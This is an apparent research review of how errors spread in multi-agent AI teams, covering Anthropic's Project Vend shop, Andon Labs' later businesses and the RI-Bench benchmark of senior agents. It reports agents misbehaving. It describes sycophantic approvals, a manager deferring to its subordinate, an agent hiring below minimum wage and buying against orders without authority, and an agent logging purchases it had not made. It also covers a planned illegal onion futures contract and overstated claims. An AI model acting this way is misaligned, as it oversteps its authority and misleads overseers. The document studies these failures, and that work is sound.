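Correction can also be much stronger than the codeword trials suggest. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B revise earlier agents' answers on topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. From one agent to the next, 54.6% of tracked claims were corrected or weakened and only 7.3% got worse. But the agents also deleted or overcorrected another 15.2%, and their revisions lowered factual accuracy from 0.789 to 0.769. The agents could check these claims against their own knowledge because the subjects were well known, whereas a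 worker usually has no knowledge of its own about what the user told the lead.

### Tests in six agent frameworks

Xie and colleagues also planted a meaningful claim in teams of three or four agents built with each of six widely used software frameworks. The claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and they put it in the standing instructions of the agent that began the work.

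| Framework | Arrangement | Average final coverage |
| :- | :- | :- |
| LangGraph | Lead and workers | 100% |
| CrewAI | Lead and workers | 100% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% |
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% |
| AutoGen | Shared conversation | 100% |
| CAMEL | Shared conversation | 100% |

The pace differed more than the final result. In chains, the claim advanced one agent at a time. In LangGraph, coverage was already high by the second message, because the lead adopted the claim and immediately passed it to its workers.

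Several teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but the claim still spread. These agents may have had no contrary evidence, so the result does not show that reviewers ignore such evidence. A reviewer that cannot look up the data source has little reason to doubt a notice that the source has moved. The experiment shows that a false claim spreads easily when it arrives as an instruction and nothing contradicts it. Many workers that receive a lead's plan are in the same situation.

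### Starting at the centre or at the edge

In the two frameworks with a lead, Xie and colleagues compared a claim planted in the lead with the same claim planted in a worker.

| Framework | Claim starts with the lead | Claim starts with a worker | Ratio |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

The gap is much larger than the model predicts. With the fitted values for a lead and workers, the model predicts that a worker's claim will spread slowly at first but eventually reach the whole team, whereas here it hardly spread. One likely reason is that β depends on the direction of the message, since a worker receives the lead's claim as part of an assignment, while the lead receives a worker's claim as one report among several. The result also fits Google's comparison of team designs, which found that a central agent contains workers' errors.

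The worker rates of 9.7% and 15.9% are oddly low, however, because a single agent that holds the claim already makes up 25% of a team of four. Xie and colleagues do not explain whether they calculated these rates in the same way as coverage. If they did, the rates suggest that the chosen worker often did not repeat the claim itself. In LangGraph, a worker acts only when the lead calls on it, so some of the planted claims may never have entered the conversation. Part of the gap could therefore be due to workers that never spoke rather than a lead that caught the false claim.

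Position also matters for other faults, such as the lost messages studied in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026). On one group of tasks, losing a message at the fourth stage of communication reduced the success rate of hierarchical teams to zero, while flat teams still succeeded at least 94.4% of the time. Losing a message one stage earlier did far less damage to the hierarchical teams. Across all the faults compared in the study, switching to a flat team rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, compared with only 0.2% to 4.5% for switching to another model.

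### Correcting a claim late

Xie and colleagues argue that a false claim becomes harder to remove over time because agents build on it, so a late correction conflicts with the assumptions, code and test criteria that followed from the claim. As evidence, they report an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work before a correction at step 2, 2.9 before one at step 4 and 3.9 before one at step 6. This evidence is thin, because a later correction will almost always have more to undo, and the count does not show whether any correction held.

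In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, Arman (2026) tested whether groups of agents would reject a false premise after being corrected. Each group of five discussed a premise, such as that Napoleon was abnormally short, for four turns and then received an authoritative correction. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 27.1% of 310 groups rejected the premise. The groups had no lead, and the opening prompt encouraged them to elaborate on the premise, so the figure may not apply to a team at work. The result does show that a clear correction can fail even when every agent receives it.

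Arman also told the agents to look for flaws in their consensus whenever their answers became too similar. This raised recovery by 17.7 percentage points with GPT-4o mini but did not help with Gemini. In a sample of the responses that followed the instruction, 94% of Gemini's kept the false premise and just gave new reasons for it, compared with 24% of GPT-4o mini's. Workers that give their lead five different arguments may therefore still share the same error.

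### Predicting the spread from each agent's behaviour

A single β for the whole team cannot represent one worker that corrects errors and another that repeats them. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, instead measure how each agent changes the errors it receives, and then combine the measurements. Their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), works as follows:

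1. The team answers the same question twice, once normally and once with an inserted error.
2. Another AI model, the observer, scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. It gives separate scores from 0 to 1 for factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task.
3. For each agent v, REPA fits two matrices to these scores. A<sub>v</sub> describes how the inserted error and earlier agents' messages combine in the agent's input, and M<sub>v</sub> describes how the agent turns differences in its input into differences in its output.
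4. For a new question, REPA measures only the inserted error and calculates its effect on each agent in the order in which they act. Each agent's predicted output feeds into the predictions for the agents that read it.

In an invented example with a single score, three workers each halve any error they receive. The lead averages their reports and passes on 90% of the remaining error. If an error of 0.8 reaches all three workers, each report contains an error of 0.4, and the final answer contains 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If it reaches only one worker, the average error in the reports is 0.4 / 3 ≈ 0.133, and the final answer contains 0.12.

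REPA's prediction for a whole team is **ŷ** = G**z**, where **z** is the inserted error and G adds up its effects along every path to the final answer. If agents exchange several rounds of messages, REPA treats each turn as a separate step, so no path returns to its start. The matrix that links the steps then has a spectral radius of zero, but the sum over paths can still be nonzero. REPA can therefore predict how an error spreads when it only flows down the hierarchy, while the condition βρ(A) > δ cannot.

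Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models and six team designs, including a hierarchy, a chain, a debate and a vote. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the rank correlation between predicted and measured spread averaged 0.84, where 1 would mean that REPA put all the conditions in the right order. A regression from the inserted error to the final output that ignored the steps in between averaged 0.47.

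REPA was much less impressive at predicting the size of the effect. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct regression.

The same pattern appeared in ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues with 150 questions in each of ten settings. Seven settings are subjects (the Roman Empire, photosynthesis, DNA, black holes, CRISPR gene editing, blockchain and machine learning), and three are existing sets of multi-step questions. Rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 (mean 0.81), while the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. A developer could use such predictions to decide which of several designs to protect first, but not to estimate how often a design will fail.

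REPA can also help to find a faulty agent. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, a version of the method identified it in 77% of cases, whereas picking the agent whose output had changed most was correct in 43%. In a separate test with disabled agents, restoring the original instructions of the one agent REPA selected raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of an intact team.

The study has two limitations. Yu and colleagues measured each agent inside the team whose behaviour they then predicted, so they did not show that tests of isolated agents can predict how a new team will behave. The observer in the prediction tests saw a note about which error had been inserted. It was instructed not to treat the note as evidence, but the note may still have influenced its scores.

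### An error in one place or in the shared input

Yu and colleagues' clearest result for hierarchies comes from inserting factual errors either at a single agent or in the input that several agents share, and counting correct final answers. Averaged over the six designs, an error at one agent reduced accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error in the shared input reduced it by 16 to 27 points.

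The largest of the three models had the highest accuracy without inserted errors, but still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong. Team design also affected how much accuracy was lost, although the most robust team was not the most accurate. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a flat team whose agents read one another's output, but only from 34% to 28% in a team that revised its work in several rounds.

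These figures show how much damage a shared error can do, but they do not isolate the lead's part in it, because the false information was in the task material and not in a plan a lead had written. A lead with access to the original material might notice a mistake there, but would be less likely to question its own plan.

The damage leads do in practice also depends on how often they make the original mistake. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures to their source, attributes 18% to 29% of failures to orchestrators and planners, and roughly half or more to agents that carry out concrete operations such as browsing the web or editing code. Workers' mistakes are the more common cause of failure, even though a lead's mistake spreads further. These shares cover only failed runs, so they leave out workers' errors that a lead caught in time.

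## Project Vend: an AI manager that approved most of what it was asked

In 2025 Anthropic assigned one AI agent to catch another's mistakes in running a real shop. The shopkeeper agent, Claudius, sold snacks and special orders to Anthropic's staff and was too generous with them. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius's new manager, Seymour Cash, rejected more than a hundred of its requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many.

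### How the shop worked

Anthropic ran the shop with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and worked alone. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes below cost. In the second phase, it ran on Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools and an AI manager.

In *Reality*, a June 2026 Latent Space podcast episode, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson explained why Claudius had a manager. Claudius behaved like a helpful assistant and said yes when customers asked for free items, so Andon Labs added a second agent with strong instructions to put profit first.

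Seymour Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel where the two agents discussed strategy. One of Seymour's messages stated the main rules: "All financial decisions require CEO approval. No pricing under 50% margin." So Seymour was both lead agent and reviewer. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls. People stocked the shelves, and they also made the purchases because Claudius had no access to a payment interface.

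The message with the rules also contains an arithmetic error. It gives a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20, which leaves $12,350.80 to earn, but Seymour put the gap at $12,287.25. The discrepancy is small, though it raises some doubt about an agent whose job includes checking prices.

### Results under the manager

| Measure | Change after Seymour Cash arrived |
| :- | :- |
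| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Requests for lenient treatment | Over 100 denied, about eight times as many approved |

The first two changes are what Anthropic wanted. But a discount costs the shop only part of the price, whereas Anthropic counts a refund or a store credit as the loss of the whole sale. Let D, G, R and C be the weekly cost of discounts, giveaways, refunds and store credits before Seymour arrived. If the average size of each stayed the same, the total weekly cost changed by

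2R + C − 0.8D − 0.5G.

Anthropic does not give the dollar amounts, so we can't tell from the table whether Seymour saved money. If discounts had cost $100 a week, giveaways $40, store credits $20 and refunds $20, the shop would now save $40 a week. If refunds had cost $50 instead, it would lose an extra $20 a week. Some refunds may also have been justified, such as those for orders that never arrived, and a growing shop would issue more refunds anyway.

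The approval ratio is just as hard to interpret. Seymour approved eight requests for every one it denied, or about 89%, which could reflect either rubber-stamping or good judgment. Suppose there were 900 requests and Seymour denied 100. If those 100 were the only unjustified requests, every decision was correct. If half of all requests were unjustified and Seymour denied requests at random, it wrongly approved about 400 and wrongly denied about 50. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to judge a sample of the requests without seeing Seymour's decisions.

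The ratio also leaves out requests that Claudius never made. An agent that has to ask permission may stop proposing its worst ideas, which could partly explain the fall in discounts. In that case, a reviewer can be useful even if it approves nearly every request.

But Claudius did not always ask the CEO first. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It did not mention that the hire would need the CEO's approval until a colleague objected.

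### How the manager came to agree

Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other co-founder, told Latent Space that Seymour was very strict at first. Claudius would then explain that a customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and Seymour would agree to an exception. After enough messages, the two agents usually ended up agreeing.

Unlike the agents in the clinical pipeline, which gave way to a senior expert, the senior agent here gave way to its subordinate. It may have done so because Claudius dealt with the customers and could always supply another argument for leniency. Arguments can matter more than rank, as they did in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

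Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an exchange in a deployment with the same structure, a CEO over two operations agents. After a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, an operations agent said that it was starting its research and that the idea could bring in over $500 a month "with zero risk". The CEO endorsed this guess without any further evidence, repeating both the figure and the "zero risk" and calling the plan an "empire transformation". Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

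Over several months, Andon Labs saw no operations agent try to overrule or bypass the CEO. This is limited evidence of obedience, since the CEO usually agreed with the agents and they had little reason to defy it.

The agents also made each other more excitable. Claudius and Seymour sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Petersson guesses that after hours of conversation, the agents' own messages fill their context windows and crowd out information from outside, and the agents drift back towards being agreeable assistants. More forceful prompts eventually reduced the problem.

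### The onion contract

The clearest failure of review began when a product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Seymour researched wholesale suppliers, found bulk prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and chose $0.65 as a middle estimate. It then proposed the following terms for 400 pounds, worth $260:

- The engineer would buy the onions directly in January.
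- If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference.
- If they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop the difference.

The shop would have bet on the price of onions without handling any, losing $60 if they cost $0.80 a pound and gaining $60 if they cost $0.50. Neither agent identified a problem, and both were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which, as Anthropic explains, bans contracts of this kind. Seymour cancelled the plan and apologised for the "initial overreach".

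The law is obscure, and a human manager could easily have missed it. Missing the weak business case is harder to excuse. The price was fixed in the middle of the expected range, so the shop could expect to break even at best, before counting the work involved. Even the most favourable price in that range would have earned the shop only 23% of the contract's value, less than half the margin Seymour demanded elsewhere. If Seymour had applied its own pricing rule, it would have rejected the contract even without knowing the law.

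The correction came from a person, but the agents' willingness to believe people also caused trouble. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee convinced Claudius without evidence that an entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius later confused choosing a name with choosing a CEO and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. The project's overseers had to give the job back to Seymour.

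### Same model, same blind spots

Anthropic offers two explanations for these failures. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius, so it shared many of Claudius's weaknesses. Anthropic also suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

The onion contract is a real case of the correlated blind spots that Reid and colleagues illustrated with an invented example. Anthropic's two explanations suggest different remedies. If the main problem is the shared model, a reviewer using another company's model might catch more. If the main problem is training for helpfulness, other companies' models may have the same weakness. Andon Labs had tried six models in its vending machines by August 2025, including some from OpenAI, and found all its agents very sycophantic. That favours the second explanation, although most of those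 agents were serving customers, not reviewing another agent's work.

A third possibility is that Seymour gave in because Claudius chose what to tell it. Project Vend cannot separate these causes. Doing so would require a controlled test of when a senior agent overrides a junior one.

### Whether procedures helped more than the manager

Anthropic credits the shop's recovery much more to procedures and tools than to Seymour, the CEO. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer requests immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. In the second, its prompt instructed it to check both with its research tools first, and its inventory system always showed what it had paid for each item. Prices rose and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic writes that pressure from the CEO "wasn't much help" and suggests it may have been a hindrance.

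There is good reason to expect this, because a supplier's price is an external check, while Seymour's approval was only a second opinion from the same model. In the exchanges Backlund describes, Claudius's account of the customer was enough to change Seymour's decision. The approval rule was also a procedure, so the useful distinction is between steps that bring in new information and steps that only require agreement.

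The evidence for Anthropic's ranking is weak, though. No comparable shop ran without a manager, and several other things changed during the second phase:

- Anthropic upgraded the model and rewrote Claudius's instructions.
- It opened machines in New York and London and added Clothius, which took over merchandise.
- Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it easier to profit from tungsten cubes.
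- Employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so the same agent would have lost less money.

The timing is only weak evidence of what made the shop profitable. Seymour was already setting targets in the third quarter of 2025, but Anthropic's chart shows consistent weekly profits only from October, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Seymour arrived well before then, so it is unlikely to be the only cause of the profits. But Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so a better model could explain the improvement as well as better procedures could.

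Anthropic had machines in three cities, so it could have switched the manager off in one city for a few weeks, then in another, without changing the tools. The estimate would be rough with so few machines, but it would be better evidence than comparing the shop before and after a dozen changes.

### Andon Labs' later businesses

Seymour and Claudius seem to work together better on newer models. Backlund told Latent Space that by June 2026 Seymour was running new projects, such as a mystery box for sale, while Claudius handled daily requests. Claudius had also become better at avoiding prices that were too low, so it needed less supervision. This is an impression, not a measurement, and Backlund added that Andon Labs had explored different team structures "too little".

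A few weeks earlier, Seymour had told Claudius in a chat channel not to buy a certain item because Seymour would buy it itself. Claudius had already started the checkout, did not see the message in time and completed the purchase. Seymour complained that this was the third time Claudius had not followed its orders. In the setup Anthropic described in 2025, Claudius needed a person to pay, but by now the agents could buy from Amazon themselves. Software that blocked the checkout until Seymour approved it would have stopped the purchase, whether or not Claudius read its messages.

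Andon Labs has since built shops and cafés around a hierarchy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive, with subagents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. The mistakes that news reports describe are mostly failures of memory:

- Mona, which runs a café in Stockholm on Google's Gemini, ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. A member of Andon Labs' staff suggested that it forgets past orders once they leave its context window, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.
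- Luna, which manages a shop in San Francisco, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It first needed a reminder of the policy it had written itself, as Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported.
- Vendo, which took orders from about 25 journalists at *Fortune*, lost track of several and noted that it had procured items when it had not. It then ordered everything the night before the event.

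Vendo's mistake is the most worrying for a hierarchy, because a manager that relied on those notes would have approved work that nobody had done. The stories about Mona and Luna mention only the agent in charge, so they may attribute mistakes to the wrong agent. In a business with a procurement subagent, the subagent could have placed a bad order.

Profit can also be a poor measure of a manager's judgment. In Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents ran 15 real businesses, all of which lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000 and that the agents could create subagents. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, but it sold nothing and turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203, largely because of its advertising.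 Over such a short period, a manager that refused every request could beat one that approved the right ones.

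## RI-Bench: how senior agents weigh, check and pass on reports

Seymour Cash's approvals did not show whether the manager had judged Claudius's requests or simply agreed to them. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* with RI-Bench, a benchmark that changes the reports a senior agent receives and records how its output changes. "RI" stands for role integrity, which means that an agent still carries out its role's responsibilities when it acts on its subordinates' material. The eight models tested repeated a planted false fact in only 2.9% of court rulings. But they followed a majority of vague reviews in 48% of decisions about conference papers, and in parliamentary reports they left out both of a witness's stated limitations for 47% of the claims they cited.

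### Why the benchmark changes the reports

A lead that weighs every argument and a lead that counts votes often reach the same decision, so the decision alone does not show which method the lead used. One part of the study used 119 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, on which the reviewers had split three to one. The researchers kept the real scores but replaced the reviews with AI-written ones. In one version, the majority's reviews cited details of the paper and the dissenter's was generic. The other version reversed this, so that only the dissenter's review was specific.

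Swapping the quality of the arguments left the agents' decision unchanged in 691 of 711 pairs. The agents may have been counting votes. But the majority agreed with the conference's real decision on 78% of the papers, so an agent that ignored the reviews and judged only the paper would usually have sided with the majority too.

The main tests therefore use cases in which doing the job and taking the obvious shortcut should produce different outputs. Each test is modelled on an institution whose public rules give the senior role a duty towards the material it receives.

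| Duty | Senior agent | Material it receives | What counts as a failure |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Weigh | Area chair and program chair of a conference | Four reviews of a paper | Siding with a generic majority against the conference's real decision |
| Check | Supreme Court judge | Arguments from both sides' lawyers | Stating a planted false fact as true |
| Relay | Chair of a UK parliamentary committee | Witnesses' written evidence | Citing a claim without either of its two stated limitations |

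The senior agent gets a folder of files that it can read and search but not edit. Because the software loads none of the files in advance, the log shows which ones the agent opened. In the median run, the agent opened all of them, so unread reports are not the usual reason for the failures. The researchers ran 12,392 such episodes. Every prompt gave the role and the task, and half also listed the role's duties.

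| Model | Followed a generic majority | Adopted the planted error | Dropped both limitations |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% → 19% | 2% → 1% | 20% → 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% → 25% | 0% → 0% | 34% → 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% → 30% | 1% → 0% | 44% → 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% → 36% | 3% → 0% | 45% → 33% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% → 33% | 5% → 6% | 57% → 34% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% → 23% | 7% → 7% | 65% → 42% |
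| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% → 27% | 4% → 4% | 60% → 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% → 29% | 2% → 3% | 48% → 29% |
| All eight | 48% → 28% | 3% → 3% | 47% → 33% |

In each cell, the left figure is for the prompt that states only the role, and the right figure is for the prompt that lists the duties.

### Weighing the reviews of a paper

At ICLR, an area chair recommends whether to accept a paper and explains why in a meta-review. ICLR's *Area Chair Guidelines* require chairs to justify the recommendation with the paper's content and the discussion of it, and advise them to draw on their own reading as well as the reviews. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found signs of significant language-model involvement in up to 49% of ICLR's 2025 meta-reviews.

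In RI-Bench, an area-chair agent reads the paper, the reviews and the authors' rebuttal, then writes a meta-review. A program-chair agent reads the same files plus the meta-review and makes the final decision. The test used 118 papers, 58 that ICLR had accepted and 60 that it had rejected, each with two packages of AI-written reviews:

- In the control package, three specific reviews support ICLR's real decision and one generic review opposes it.
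- In the adversarial package, three generic reviews oppose the real decision and one specific review supports it.

With only the role in the prompt, the agents sided with the majority in 99% of control cases and 48% of adversarial ones. Across both prompts, switching from the control to the adversarial package moved 621 of 1,878 decisions away from ICLR's and towards the generic majority, and only 5 the other way. The reviews clearly influenced the agents, but the packages differ in scores, verdicts and level of detail, so this comparison can't show which of these mattered.

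ICLR's decision is also an imperfect standard. In an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, two human committees independently judged the same papers and disagreed on 23% of them (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). RI-Bench reduces this problem by using papers with clearly high or low average scores, but a model that disagrees with ICLR is not necessarily wrong.

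Xie, Zhang and colleagues ran several controls to find out why the agents sided with the majority. The tests that varied the size of the majority used 30 papers and four models, and the others used all 118 papers and all eight models.

| What the agents read | What the researchers counted | Role only | Duties listed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Adversarial package | Decisions with the majority | 48% | 28% |
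| Paper alone | Decisions against ICLR's | 31% | 34% |
| Two specific reviews for ICLR's decision, two generic against | Decisions with the specific side | 86% | 83% |
| Two specific reviews against ICLR's decision, two generic for | Decisions with the specific side | 51% | 48% |
| Generic majority of 2 to 1 | Decisions with the majority | 28% | 24% |
| Generic majority of 3 to 1 | Decisions with the majority | 53% | 27% |
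| Generic majority of 4 to 1 | Decisions with the majority | 62% | 37% |

The paper-only control matters most for interpreting the 48%, because agents that saw no reviews still decided against ICLR 31% of the time. The adversarial package therefore added only 17 percentage points. It added nothing for Claude Opus 5, which decided against ICLR 20% of the time in both conditions, and 47 points for GLM-5.3. These differences may understate the majority's influence, because the adversarial package also contains a specific review that supports ICLR's decision, which should have moved some agents back toward it.

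Some models also lean towards one verdict. Across both prompts, GPT-5.6 Luna followed a generic majority in rejecting 72% of the accepted papers but in accepting only 15% of the rejected ones, so much of its majority-following looks like a tendency to reject. GLM-5.3-Flash leaned towards accepting, following the majority on 16% of the accepted papers and 50% of the rejected ones.

Removing every numerical score lowered majority-following by only 3 points, so the agents were responding mainly to the reviews' arguments. When the reviews split two to two, the agents tended to favour the specific side. Compared with the agents' decisions from the paper alone, specific reviews raised support for their verdict by 17 points when that verdict agreed with ICLR and by 20 when it disagreed, so detail persuaded the agents about equally well in both cases. As the majority grew, it increasingly outweighed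 detail.

The lone dissenter may not have deserved to win. In a small pilot, two annotators with machine-learning expertise checked the reviews of four papers. They rated 13 and 11 of the dissenter's 16 points as accurate, compared with 10 and 5 of one majority reviewer's 16. But one annotator judged the majority side better grounded overall on all four papers, and the other did so on three. A chair that sided with the majority on those papers could have been weighing the arguments properly.

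### What a list of duties changes

In the longer prompt, the area chair's instructions were to judge arguments by their evidence rather than by vote counts, engage with minority concerns and resist reviewers' sentiment. The program chair's were to decide independently and override any recommendation that merely tallied votes. Majority-following fell from 48% to 28%, below the 34% rate at which agents with the same prompt disagreed with ICLR's decisions when given only the paper.

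The instructions also made agents less willing to follow a good majority. In the control package, where three specific reviews supported ICLR's decision, agreement with the majority fell from 99% to 91%. It fell furthest for GPT-5.6 Sol (99% to 84%) and Luna (97% to 83%). So part of the improvement seems to come from general distrust of majorities rather than better judgment of arguments.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the majority is wrong. If we take ICLR's decision as correct, listing the duties gains about 21 points in adversarial cases and loses about 8 in control cases. Let q be the share of a lead's cases that resemble the adversarial package. The net change in accuracy is

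0.21q − 0.08(1 − q),

which is positive only if q is above about 28%. A lead whose reviewers are usually right and well informed could do worse with the longer prompt. The calculation assumes that real cases resemble one of the two packages, but it shows why a test made up entirely of misleading majorities would exaggerate the benefit of such instructions.

The list barely helped Claude Opus 5 in this test, probably because the majority had no measurable influence on it to begin with.

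### Whether the program chair rubber-stamped

The program chair had everything it needed to reach its own decision, including the paper and all the reviews. When the prompt gave only its role, it still agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 adversarial cases (98.8%). When the area chair followed a generic majority, the program chair almost never reversed the recommendation. Listing its duties in the prompt raised disagreements to 48 of 939 cases, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B accounted for 28 of them.

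This looks like rubber-stamping, but an independent check could produce the same figure. The same model played both chairs, and both read the same files. Suppose that on a given paper the model sides with the majority with probability p. Two runs that know nothing of each other then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If p were 0.48 for every paper, independent chairs would agree only half the time, and 98.8% would be strong evidence of deference. But the overall rate of 48% could also arise if the model almost always followed the majority on about half the papers and almost never on the rest. If p were 0.99 on the first group and 0.01 on the second, independent chairs would agree 98% of the time.

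In the test with real votes, 97.2% of the paired decisions were identical, even though neither run had access to the other's result and the researchers had swapped which side argued well. This suggests that the models' decisions are highly repeatable. Those cases were probably easier to repeat, because the majority usually agreed with the paper's merits, so the comparison does not rule out rubber-stamping, but most of the agreement can be explained without it.

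Other research suggests that two copies of a model are likely to reason alike. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the defects that pairs of AI reviewers reported. When both reviewers ran on the same model, 52.2% of the defects found by either were reported by both, compared with 37% to 46% when they ran on different models. Different models might not be fully independent either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer.

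To test whether the program chair rubber-stamps decisions, researchers could give it a meta-review that recommends the opposite of what the area chair decided and leave the rest of the file unchanged. A chair that rubber-stamps would approve the recommendation, while one that judges the paper would often reverse it. A run without a meta-review would show what the program chair decides alone. Whatever the results, developers have reason to be sceptical of the second approval, since it changed only 11 of 944 decisions.

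### Checking a lawyer's claim against the record

In the court test, a judge agent reads the facts of a real US Supreme Court case and excerpts from both sides' oral arguments, then writes a ruling. The researchers altered one procedural fact in one side's excerpts, most often what the lower court had decided, and left the official record correct. They ran each of the 120 cases twice, once with the error in the winning side's excerpts and once with it in the losing side's.

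The judges stated the false fact as true in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. Three models, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, produced 81 of the 111. Which side made the error had no measurable effect.

With only the role in the prompt, 86% of the judges' rulings gave the correct fact without commenting on the lawyer's version, and 9% identified the lawyer's statement as wrong. Listing the judge's duties raised the share of explicit corrections to 25% but did not make judges adopt the error less often. Claude Opus 5's share of explicit corrections rose from 53% to 84%, while Luna's and Qwen's stayed at zero.

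When a lead silently corrects a worker's mistake, the final answer is right, but the worker is not told about the mistake, and another agent that has read the same report may still repeat it. Explicitly rejecting the claim gives the rest of the team a chance to drop it.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify each ruling and required it to quote the passage supporting each label. Three people labelled 100 rulings without seeing the model's labels. The model agreed moderately well with their majority label (κ = 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It seems to have overcounted adoption, because the majority confirmed only 5 of 15 adoption labels. Adjusting for this would lower the adoption rate from 3% to about 1%. One annotator's labels would raise it to 13%, but that annotator departed from the written guideline.

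### Passing on a witness's limitations

A committee chair who reports evidence to Parliament should also report its limits. Suppose a witness writes that a subsidy raised farm incomes, according to provisional data from 200 farms in Wales. If the chair reports only that the subsidy raised farm incomes, a narrow finding becomes a general one, even though a reader who checks the citation will find that the witness said something similar.

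RI-Bench adds limitations to real submissions to 120 inquiries. For each inquiry, the researchers chose one important claim from each of two opposing witnesses and rewrote each claim to include two limitations, such as a sample size, a time period or a warning that the result was provisional. The chair agents then wrote reports with numbered conclusions.

When the prompt gave only their role, the agents cited 877 of the 1,920 claims and dropped both limitations from 410 of those (47%). Claude Opus 5 did so for 20% of the claims it cited and GLM-5.3-Flash for 65%. The measure is lenient because a report passed if it kept only one of the two limitations. It also excludes claims that the report left out entirely, which were more than half of the total. Leaving out a claim can be reasonable when a report condenses many submissions, but it can also lose a worker's finding.

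Listing the duties reduced the loss to 33%. None of the seven duties mentioned a witness's limitations directly, although one told the chair to distinguish uncertain evidence from established findings. The agents also cited more claims with this prompt, so some of the improvement could have come from choosing different claims. But the loss also fell from 46% to 33% among the 723 claims that the same model had cited under both prompts. With the longer prompt, the agents restored the limitations of 139 of these claims but dropped those of 51 others.

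Human annotators disagreed widely about how often the limitations were missing. One found that 14% of the cited claims in the sample had lost both limitations, and another found 85%. The majority's figure was 47%, the same as the machine's. The results are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a lead will drop a limitation. Even the size of the longer prompt's benefit is uncertain. It fell from 14 points to 8 after adjustment for the annotators' majority labels, and according to one annotator there was no benefit.

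In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found a similar problem in research reports with real sources. For each conclusion in a report, one agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then rated how far the conclusion overstated the evidence. Each of the seven systems materially overstated at least 22% of its conclusions on every set of questions, and Gemini Deep Research did so for 85% to 93%.

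One reason is that the agents often had not read their sources. Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%, and both relied on search snippets for the rest. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave each model the full text of those documents, instructions to match its claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that materially overstated the evidence.

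| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

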